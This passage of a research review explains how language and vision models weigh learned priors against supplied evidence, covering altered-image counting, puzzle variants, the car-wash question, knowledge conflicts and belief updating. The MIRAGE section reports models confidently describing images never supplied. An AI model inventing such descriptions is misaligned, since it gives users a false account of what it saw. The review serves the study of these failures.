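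The two newest models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both tested with reasoning switched off. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The best score on altered pictures, 64.6%, came from Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and results without reasoning are little evidence of how those models would perform with it. In the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points.

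Other interventions produced similar gains. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points. Warning that some pictures were digitally altered added the same amount, but barely changed people's scores. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant parts of the picture added 3.3 points, which again suggests that the models had some of the visual information without using it.

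The two studies disagree about model size. In *CounterCount*, larger models were mostly better than smaller ones from the same family. Vo and colleagues found higher bias rates in the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, and suggested that more knowledge brings more bias. They also found that naming the subject in the question ("this Sudoku puzzle") lowered two models' accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues saw almost no change when they replaced names with general words such as "animal". These last two results are compatible, because a clear picture of a parrot is enough to bring up the usual answer, and a name may add to the effect when the picture is less clear, as with a board of chess pieces.

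A third test covers more than counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports these results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Type of question | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures | Answers that followed the prior, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
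| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

The effect is most extreme in counting. In the industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions than on the originals, so a change to a familiar picture does not always mislead a model. The medical result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 also got nearly two fifths of the original questions wrong, so researchers can't tell how many of its errors on the altered versions come from the prior.

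### Descriptions of pictures that are not there

A question alone can lead a model to describe a picture it was never given. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that the researchers never supplied, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Instead of pointing out that the picture was missing, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

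With no picture, the answer can only come from the question and the prior. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. Most people who have an electrocardiogram are not having a heart attack. The model probably favors disease because published medical images, and the text around them, are mostly about disease. A model's prior reflects how often things appear in its training data, which can differ greatly from how often they happen.

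Guesses of this kind can score well on tests of vision. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six standard benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Part of that is luck, since the calculation does not subtract the score expected from random guessing on multiple-choice questions. They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and on new questions it beat both the leading vision models and the average radiologist. Luck can't explain that result, so the wording of the questions and answer options must have contained many clues to the answers.

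They then removed every question that any of three models could answer without the picture. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the pictures was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. These questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 20%. The model may have scored below chance because it often kept the answer it would have given without the picture, and the filter had left only questions on which that answer was wrong.

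Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use pictures, and they did not study the internal cause. GPT-5.1 became less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said there was no picture and asked for a guess. The researchers think the model uses more hidden cues when it proceeds as if the picture were there.

Training can reduce the invented descriptions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it lowered the rate of such answers to missing or wrong pictures from 45–88% to 3–18%, but also made the models refuse some requests with valid pictures. Contrastive decoding instead works while the model is answering, by comparing its predictions with and without the picture.

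### Puzzles with one condition changed

Written puzzles state the altered detail in words, so poor image recognition can't explain a model's mistakes on them. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. Of these, 84 are adapted from mathematics competitions and a mathematics benchmark, and 80 from ten well-known puzzles.

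One of these is Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits produces a new pair each month, the new pairs breed in turn, and the total grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. Jang and colleagues made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

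To measure how far a chain of thought follows the familiar solution, the researchers split it into paragraphs and turn each one into a vector that represents its meaning. They compare that vector with the vectors for two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original:

contamination ratio = (1/p) × Σᵢ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_orig) > cos(rᵢ, r_mod)]

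Here p is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is the vector for paragraph i, and r_orig and r_mod are the vectors for the two solutions. The cosine similarity, cos, is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If 6 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 30%.

Accuracy hardly changed up to a contamination ratio of about 40% and dropped sharply beyond that. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, contamination increased as the reasoning went on. The measure is crude, because a paragraph that mentions the Fibonacci sequence only to reject it may still count as contaminated. This may partly explain why moderate ratios hardly affect accuracy.

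Jang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more rigid than ordinary ones. One comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary open model, and QwQ-32B, its reasoning counterpart. They report accuracy over all attempts and over only those in which another language model judged that the tested model had correctly noted the altered conditions.

| Problems | Attempts counted | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
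|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | All | 45.8% ± 7.2 | 42.5% ± 6.6 |
| | Conditions noted | 59.1% ± 7.8 | 49.2% ± 6.8 |
| Benchmark mathematics | All | 40.9% ± 5.7 | 34.8% ± 5.7 |
| | Conditions noted | 56.0% ± 6.0 | 47.6% ± 5.9 |
| Puzzles | All | 30.2% ± 3.5 | 38.4% ± 4.4 |
| | Conditions noted | 40.9% ± 4.0 | 39.1% ± 4.4 |

This pair gives the conclusion little support. The margins overlap in every row except accuracy over all puzzle attempts, where the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, is ahead. The adjustment itself also favours the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B noted the conditions in 73% of its puzzle attempts and QwQ-32B in 98%, so the adjustment discards far more of Qwen2.5-32B's failures.

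Models that can run with reasoning on or off provide better evidence. Across all puzzle attempts, Qwen3-32B scored 68% without reasoning and 37% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. Long reasoning can therefore make some models more likely to return to the familiar problem. All 80 puzzles come from only ten originals, so a few unusual originals could strongly affect these scores.

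A more charitable reading of the errors is that the model's prior is about what the user meant to ask. People mistype or misremember famous puzzles more often than they alter them to trick someone, so a reader given a rabbit problem with infertile rabbits may reasonably suspect a mistake. In that case, the usual answer may even be the helpful one. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a mistake isn't wrong in itself.

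To test whether Qwen3-32B mistook the alterations for typing errors, researchers told it that the problems contained none and that it had to follow the instructions. The best of three versions of this hint raised its accuracy from 30% to 43% on the altered competition problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered benchmark problems. On the original problems it scored 73% and 86%. Suspicion of a typing error may explain some of the gap between the original and altered problems, but most of the gap remained with the hint.

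The altered problems were not too hard for the model either. Cutting its reasoning short at 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 73% to 29%. A short limit is therefore not a general fix. Others have tried training instead, for example on games with inverted rules.

### Walk or drive to the car wash

In 2026 a much simpler question became popular. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began with a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on four chatbots and got "walk" from all of them.

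This question is not quite a counterfactual test, because it leaves out the decisive fact instead of altering a famous original. The usual answer here is the general advice that people should walk short distances.

The largest test is Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, done for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. He required each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive", the correct answer. When he repeated the question ten times, five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were never right. A single correct answer could also be misleading. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave much the same argument in all ten later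 runs, but chose "walk".

Of 10,000 people who answered the same question through a survey company, 71.5% chose "drive". That is better than most of the models did, but low for a question with an obvious answer. Some people probably clicked without thinking, and some may have imagined a different situation, since the question doesn't include the car's location. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar assumption when it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

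Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because its article recommends giving models better context and it sells tools for doing so. Many models also fail in independent studies, but how often depends heavily on the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in none of 20 trials with the bare question, but in 85% of trials when a short prompt told it to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action. The prompt contained no facts about cars, so the model already had the knowledge it needed. The improvement is also evidence against the idea that the question's wording is hopelessly ambiguous.

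The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with that short prompt. When Jo placed the same instruction inside the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one case, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk." before correctly explaining that the car had to be at the car wash.

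One question can't show how general the problem is. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions with similar traps. Scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Questions about trips where an object has to come along, such as taking a boat to a repair dock, were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%, but there were only five of them. Tang did not test people, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each model answered each question ten times or three.

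A model can know how a car wash works and still recommend walking to one. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this error to salience. The question states the distance as a number, which draws the model towards "walk", but only implies that the car is needed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests this more closely by varying the distance and comparing the car wash with a coffee shop, where the right choice does depend on distance. Six of the seven models preferred "walk" for a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings. Hiding the distance moved every model towards "drive".

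In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash changed with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop. If a model had treated the car as a requirement, distance would have made no difference to its answer about the car wash. Instead, the car wash only lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds, which here means the gap between the scores of the two answers. For example, if a model favoured walking to the coffee shop by 8 and the car wash lowered that by 5, it would still favour walking by 3, or about 20 to 1.

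The models therefore treat the need for the car as one more piece of evidence to weigh against the short distance, when it should decide the answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the exception among the seven and chose "drive" in all six phrasings, but its preference also varied with distance. Its success seems to depend on how the two influences balance. In Wunderlich's test, which used a distance of 50 metres and recorded answers differently, it was right in only one of ten runs.

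## How a model weighs what it already believes against new evidence

In the car wash test, the models had to infer that the car needed to come along. In many other situations, a document, a calculator or a user supplies an answer, and the model has to choose between that answer and its own. It can then err by keeping a wrong belief despite good evidence or by giving up a correct one because of bad evidence.

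### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

Researchers call a disagreement between a model's stored facts and a supplied text a knowledge conflict. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts automatically. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer wherever it appeared, so that one passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

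memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Their models were versions of T5, an older Google model, fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. When the answer to a question had appeared in the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. When it had not, the ratio was only 1.5% for the main model, so the memorized answers came mostly from fine-tuning. The models also relied more on memory if their fine-tuning passages had often lacked the answer, presumably because they had learned that the passage might not help. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio to under 3%.

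Three years later, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that the more common mistake was to follow an incorrect document. The study asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that was either correct or altered.

| Model | Own answer right, document wrong: kept own answer | Own answer right, document wrong: took document's answer | Own answer wrong, document right: kept own answer |
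|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% |

In the remaining cases the models gave some other answer. They deferred to the documents partly because the prompt told them to use the supplied text. Deferring is also sensible when documents are usually right, but Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more wrong documents than a normal search would return.

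The models sometimes kept their own answer when a document contradicted it. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

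Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the two answers. They kept the model's own answer when its probability ranked higher among the model's own answers than the document-based answer's probability ranked among document-based answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where either the document or the model was right, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% by the study's overall measure.

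### A formula for combining a belief with evidence

The prior weight that Kawada and Kellis measured is part of an equation for how far evidence moves a model's probabilities. If a source proposes answer v, and y is any other answer, then

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + push

Here q denotes the probabilities before the evidence and p those after it. Each logarithm is the log-odds of v against y. The prior weight, w, multiplies the initial log-odds, and the push is how much the evidence favours v over y. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner w is 1, because new evidence adds to its prior beliefs without erasing any of them.

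Suppose that a model computing 4 × 28 + 15 favours the correct answer, 127, over 137 by 20 to 1, a lead of 3.0 in log-odds. A calculator then reports 137, which shifts the log-odds by 2.0 towards that answer. A Bayesian reasoner would still favour 127 by 1.0, or 2.7 to 1. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 would start with a lead of only 1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, so the same report would switch it to the wrong answer, which it would favour by 0.8, or 2.2 to 1.

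To test the equation, Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The problems came from eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logic, physics, molecular sequences, quantum systems and genetics. Each model solved problems alone, judged proposed answers, and solved the problems again with a proposed answer in the prompt. These were separate trials, so the prompt did not include the model's earlier judgement.

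To estimate the prior weight, researchers suggested several wrong numbers for the same problem and measured each number's log-odds against the correct answer before and after it appeared in the prompt. If one number's log-odds start one unit higher than another's and end 0.4 units higher, the prior weight is 0.4.

The arithmetic weights of 0.20 to 0.65 for nine of the models are averages over different sources. The weights were between 0.00 and 0.44 when the number came from a tool, and between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user stated it. Gemma 4 E4B kept none of its initial preference after a tool reported a number. The weight also varied by subject, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.64 in arithmetic but only 0.17 in logic. A prior weight measured with one source or subject should therefore not be assumed to hold for another.

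Actual log-odds were often much larger than in the worked example. An ordinary wrong number started with an average log-probability between −8.4 and −17.1, and appearing in the prompt gave it a push of between 7 and 36. With a lead of 10 and a push of 7, a Bayesian reasoner would keep its original answer by a margin of 3. A model with a weight of 0.4 would switch, because its lead would shrink to 4, which is less than the push.

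A push of 7 can be reasonable. If a calculator is right 95% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 other numbers, it is 1,900 times as likely to report 137 when the answer is 137 as when the answer is 127. That is a push of about 7.5. A push of 36 would be reasonable only if the calculator were almost never wrong.

The equation is only approximate for the full set of answers, because some of the push also reached nearby numbers, including the correct one. It predicts that the model will discount its original belief again when a second message arrives, so that a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.16 and a lead of 20 to 1 becomes 1.6 to 1. In tests with two messages, later messages counted for more, and agreeing messages had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The equation predicts both results, but most of the models discounted less than it implied. They also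 largely ignored exact repeats, which the equation does not predict.

### Wrong answers that the model already favours

Even a prior with low weight has some influence, which makes a model especially vulnerable to its own mistakes. Kawada and Kellis had each model answer every arithmetic problem 48 times and identified its most common wrong answer. They then proposed that number to the model in some trials, and in others proposed a wrong number that it had not produced but that was about as far from the correct answer.

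All nine models accepted their own common mistake more often than they accepted other numbers. Gemma 4 31B accepted its common mistake 65% of the time, compared with 6% for the other numbers. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for the other numbers. The gap was smallest in Qwen3-4B, at 6 percentage points, but that model accepted almost any number, which left little room for a difference.

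A tool can therefore do more harm than another with the same error rate if its mistakes are ones the model was already inclined to make. This is a realistic risk when several AI agents check each other's work. Agents built on the same model probably share many of its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

All nine models also accepted a number more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user introduced it with "I believe the answer is". The median difference was 18 percentage points. The models could not check whether a calculator was involved, so anyone who could write in the conversation could make them more likely to accept a number by claiming that it came from one.

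Bad evidence sometimes helped. On problems that a model could almost never solve alone, seeing a wrong answer close to the correct one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. The same kind of hint reduced accuracy on problems the model would usually have solved, in one case from 76% to 22%. Whether a source is worth consulting therefore depends partly on how good the model already is at the problem.

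### Accepting an answer after rejecting it

Kawada and Kellis tested whether a model resists a wrong answer that it can recognize as wrong. They used logic problems in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy, because the model only has to go through the clauses.

Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models prompts containing a faulty solution, and the models adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials. When they asked the models only to judge the same solutions, and let them write out their work, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the solutions and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. In the first task, each model adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it rejected when judging, and Qwen3-32B adopted all of them even though it rejected every faulty solution as a judge.

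The test of written-out checking used only faulty solutions, so a model that called every solution invalid would also have scored well. But eleven models had balanced accuracies of 67% to 100% on a separate test of individual clauses, which included valid cases. Guessing would get 50% on that test, so a habit of answering "invalid" is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The models probably copied the proposed solution without checking it, even though they were able to. The results don't show that they knowingly gave wrong answers, because they did the checking in a different trial and nothing in the main task told them to check. Results on the science problems support this explanation. Most models wrote very little before answering, even when they had room for thousands of tokens. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45% in the third of trials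 where it wrote least to 21% in the third where it wrote most. When it had to answer immediately, the rate was 93%.

### How the proposed answer takes over

Kawada and Kellis also looked at this process inside some of the networks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the model's common mistake as the leading candidate on 48% of arithmetic problems before the prompt included a proposed answer, while the correct answer led on only 13%. Adding the mistake to the prompt made it the leading candidate on 98%, mainly by raising its score. The correct answer's score fell only a little.

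The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of the residual stream from one run of the model into another, to find where the proposed number takes effect. They ran the same problem with two different proposed numbers and swapped the vectors either at the number itself or at the place where the model writes its answer. Swapping at the number had the larger effect on the model's preference until about 79% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B, after which swapping at the answer had the larger effect.

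In Llama's upper layers, blocking later tokens from attending to the proposed number returned the probabilities almost to what they had been without it. The model's original preference was therefore still available, and the proposed number's influence had been added to it.

A further experiment may explain why a model can detect an error without acting on it. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to check, and a simple classifier could tell from the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B whether a proposed number had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy for Llama and 75% for Gemma. The researchers then steered each model by adding a vector to its residual stream along the direction that carried this distinction. This raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed numbers from 37% to 53% but left Llama's answers unchanged. Llama's internal vectors contained the information, at least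 in a form a classifier could read, but its decision did not depend on it. These internal experiments are weaker evidence than the behavioural results because they cover only a few models, and the full set of stages was tested in only about two.

### Too little weight as well as too much

A prior weight below 1 means that the model gives its initial belief too little influence. With ciphers and five-legged dogs, models seemed to have the opposite problem, giving the familiar answer too often. The equation can account for both. A model has to extract the number of legs from a picture, and if it does so poorly, the evidence changes its belief only slightly, so even an underweighted prior can determine the answer. A number typed into the prompt doesn't have to be extracted this way, so it changes the belief much more. This explanation is plausible, but Kawada and Kellis did not test it on pictures.

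Weakening the prior therefore does not always improve a model's answers. Context-aware decoding, for example, favours whatever a supplied document makes more probable, which helps when the document is right but makes answers worse when the document contradicts a correct belief.

Newer models also overreact to evidence in a more realistic setting. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity. They revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They compared the changes in the models' stated log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be correct. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1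 means they were too large.

Every model had a slope below 1, meaning that new evidence moved it too far. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, so its changes were about eight times too large. The best slope, 0.89, came from a version of the Qwen model that Igoe and colleagues had trained to state accurate probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell between these two. The study does not show that the models discounted their priors, because overestimating the strength of the new evidence would have the same effect.

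In other tasks, the evidence barely affects a model's performance. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) gave models labelled examples and asked for a rule that separates two groups, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, funny and unfunny jokes, or chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They then tested how accurately each rule classified new cases. GPT-4o's best rules averaged 68.56% accuracy with 30 examples in the prompt and 68.62% with none.

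This alone does not prove that the model ignored the examples, because its training text contains a lot of writing about fake reviews and pneumonia, and 30 examples may add nothing new. Swapping the labels is a better test. A rule that matched the swapped examples should do worse than chance on correctly labelled cases, but in most tests accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points. The largest drop was about 4.5 points, for hotel reviews.

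Liu and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked a model for a rule about positive sentiment and gave it six examples, five of which were actually negative. The model tended to cite the one positive example as support and leave out the rest. Since the instructions had already named the category, the model may have treated the other examples as labelling errors, as a person might. The study shows that a few contradictory examples have little effect when the category's name already suggests a familiar rule. It does not show how a model would treat examples of a category for which it has no familiar rule.

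### The same answer held with different firmness

Two people can give the same estimate but differ in how easily they would change it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%. These figures use the standard rule for a coin whose bias is completely unknown before the tosses, which puts the chance of heads at (k + 1) / (n + 2) after k heads in n tosses.

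Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this to separate a belief's content, meaning its current prediction, from its weight, meaning the number of new observations it is worth. This weight is a count of observations, unlike the prior weight of Kawada and Kellis, which is a fraction. To measure it, Li and colleagues give a model information about a coin, add m new tosses, and fit the model's new estimate with the equation

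new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

The weight is then m × a / S. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and m = 16 new ones would have a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, which gives a weight of 64. A model with a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 would give the same 64 old tosses a weight of only 20.

Li and colleagues supplied the 64 tosses either as a record, which lists every outcome, or as a summary, which states how many heads and tails there were. The two contain the same evidence about the coin. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or as the probability of heads on the next toss. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The larger models show how much depends on the form of the evidence and the question:

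| Model | Record, next hundred tosses | Summary, next hundred tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The same model can hold a belief too weakly or too strongly given the same evidence. Qwen3-32B treated 64 tosses as if they were 24 in one case and 128 in another. The largest model was as far from 64 as the smaller ones.

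The difference remained when the starting estimates agreed. Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had produced nearly the same answer about the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when they followed a summary as when they followed a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far when they followed a record. In Qwen3-32B, they moved it about as far in both cases.

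Writing out the counts largely fixed this. Three of the models reasoned before answering, listing the old counts, adding the new ones and calculating the answer from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count, which suggests that it was using what it had written.

Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasoned before answering, so its good result is weak evidence of how it would do without reasoning.

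Li and colleagues suggest that the models store an answer but not the amount of evidence behind it, and have to reread the prompt each time to recover its strength. They tested this by steering some of the models towards the answer that a different record of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, at most 12% and 24% of the change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42% and 43% when the belief was based on a real record. An unrelated passage of the same length did not remove the change, so the new evidence was responsible. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief lasted about as well as one based on a real record, so the explanation may not hold for every model design.

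A preference from pretraining has no supporting text in the prompt, which might be one reason models give it up so easily when a tool's output contradicts it. This is speculative, because Li and colleagues tested only beliefs they had set through the prompt or by steering.

### Earlier estimates written into the prompt

The same problem arises when a prompt includes the model's own previous conclusion. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to ask models how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. In a controlled test with Qwen3-8B, they kept the current medical evidence the same and raised only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt, from 10% to 90%. The new estimate rose by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a similar test about drugs that raise blood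 pressure, the estimate shifted by 24.5 points.

This earlier estimate is part of the prompt, so in Kawada and Kellis's equation it belongs with the evidence, not with the preferences the model learned in training. The result shows how strongly a supplied number can influence a judgement, but it can't show how much weight Qwen3-8B gives to what it learned about intensive care in pretraining.

Seeing their own real earlier estimates increased the average error of all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's error grew in 46% of later assessments, shrank in 30% and stayed the same in the rest. Some influence would still be reasonable, because a previous assessment may contain information that the current measurements lack. Qwen3-8B was only slightly better than chance at ranking patients by risk, so a model that was better at this might make better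 use of its earlier estimates.

The direction of the evidence also mattered. When Zeng and Zhang altered the breathing measurements to show a strong deterioration, Qwen3-8B raised its estimate by 45 points on average, but an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. After they adjusted for that, a gap remained for moderate and strong changes. For slight changes, the adjusted gap was small and in the opposite direction.

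Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced the average shift towards the earlier estimate by 1.3 points, but the average error rose by 0.4 points. The model did not get any better at reading the new measurements.

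## How to find out what a model's prior is

Researchers cannot directly read a preference that a model learned in training, as they can an estimate in a prompt, so they infer it in four main ways. They count strings in the training text, withhold the input, ask the model for random draws, or feed its answers back to it in a chain. The results can differ because each method also picks up things other than the prior.

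### Counting strings in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. They then tested three models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on it, with questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

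With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J, answered 36% of multiplication problems correctly, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. It answered 88% of addition problems correctly, and the gap was 16.8 points. When the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, GPT-J reached 100% with 16 examples and the gap disappeared.

These frequencies measure how common the first number in the question is. To measure a prior over answers, researchers have to count the answers. Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the gap.

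Counting has since become much easier. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that stores every position in a corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a string are therefore stored side by side, and the program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation lists thirteen searchable collections, including the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the open model OLMo-2 32B Instruct. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more compact version that makes raw web text searchable, and its own *API Endpoint* now covers seven web crawls from January to July 2025. In October 2026, *The COUNT* added counts of short token sequences from the full Dolma 3 pretraining corpus.

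The counts need care because Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" finds the word but not the letter inside other words. To count medical diagnoses, *Counting Clues* (2025) had to add up the counts for versions with and without capitals and leading spaces. Some things also have several names, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps one count for mentions under any name and another for mentions under a particular name.

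A search can return a count of zero even when matching texts exist. For very common words, infini-gram examines only a sample of documents, so a search for texts with both "birds" and "oil" may find none, according to its documentation. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, starts every batch of searches with a sentence that is certain to occur in the corpus, to check that the tool is working.

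Counts from one corpus are also a poor substitute for counts from another. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from six novels appear in the training data of two model families, and the two sets of counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Counts of single words probably agree much better, but for longer strings a researcher needs the tested model's own training data, which most companies do not release.

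A plain count also ignores the prompt. Dividing the count of "natural language processing" by the count of "natural language" gives the probability of "processing" after those two words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* used such estimates for sequences of up to five words. Whole prompts rarely occur in the corpus, so this method cannot give a model's prior after a whole prompt.

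Even a correct count doesn't show that frequency caused an answer. In OLMo-2's training data, France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. If a model answers "France" to "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", it may have picked the more frequent name or just the first one in the question. Larger countries also get more mentions, so the more frequent name tends to be the correct answer.

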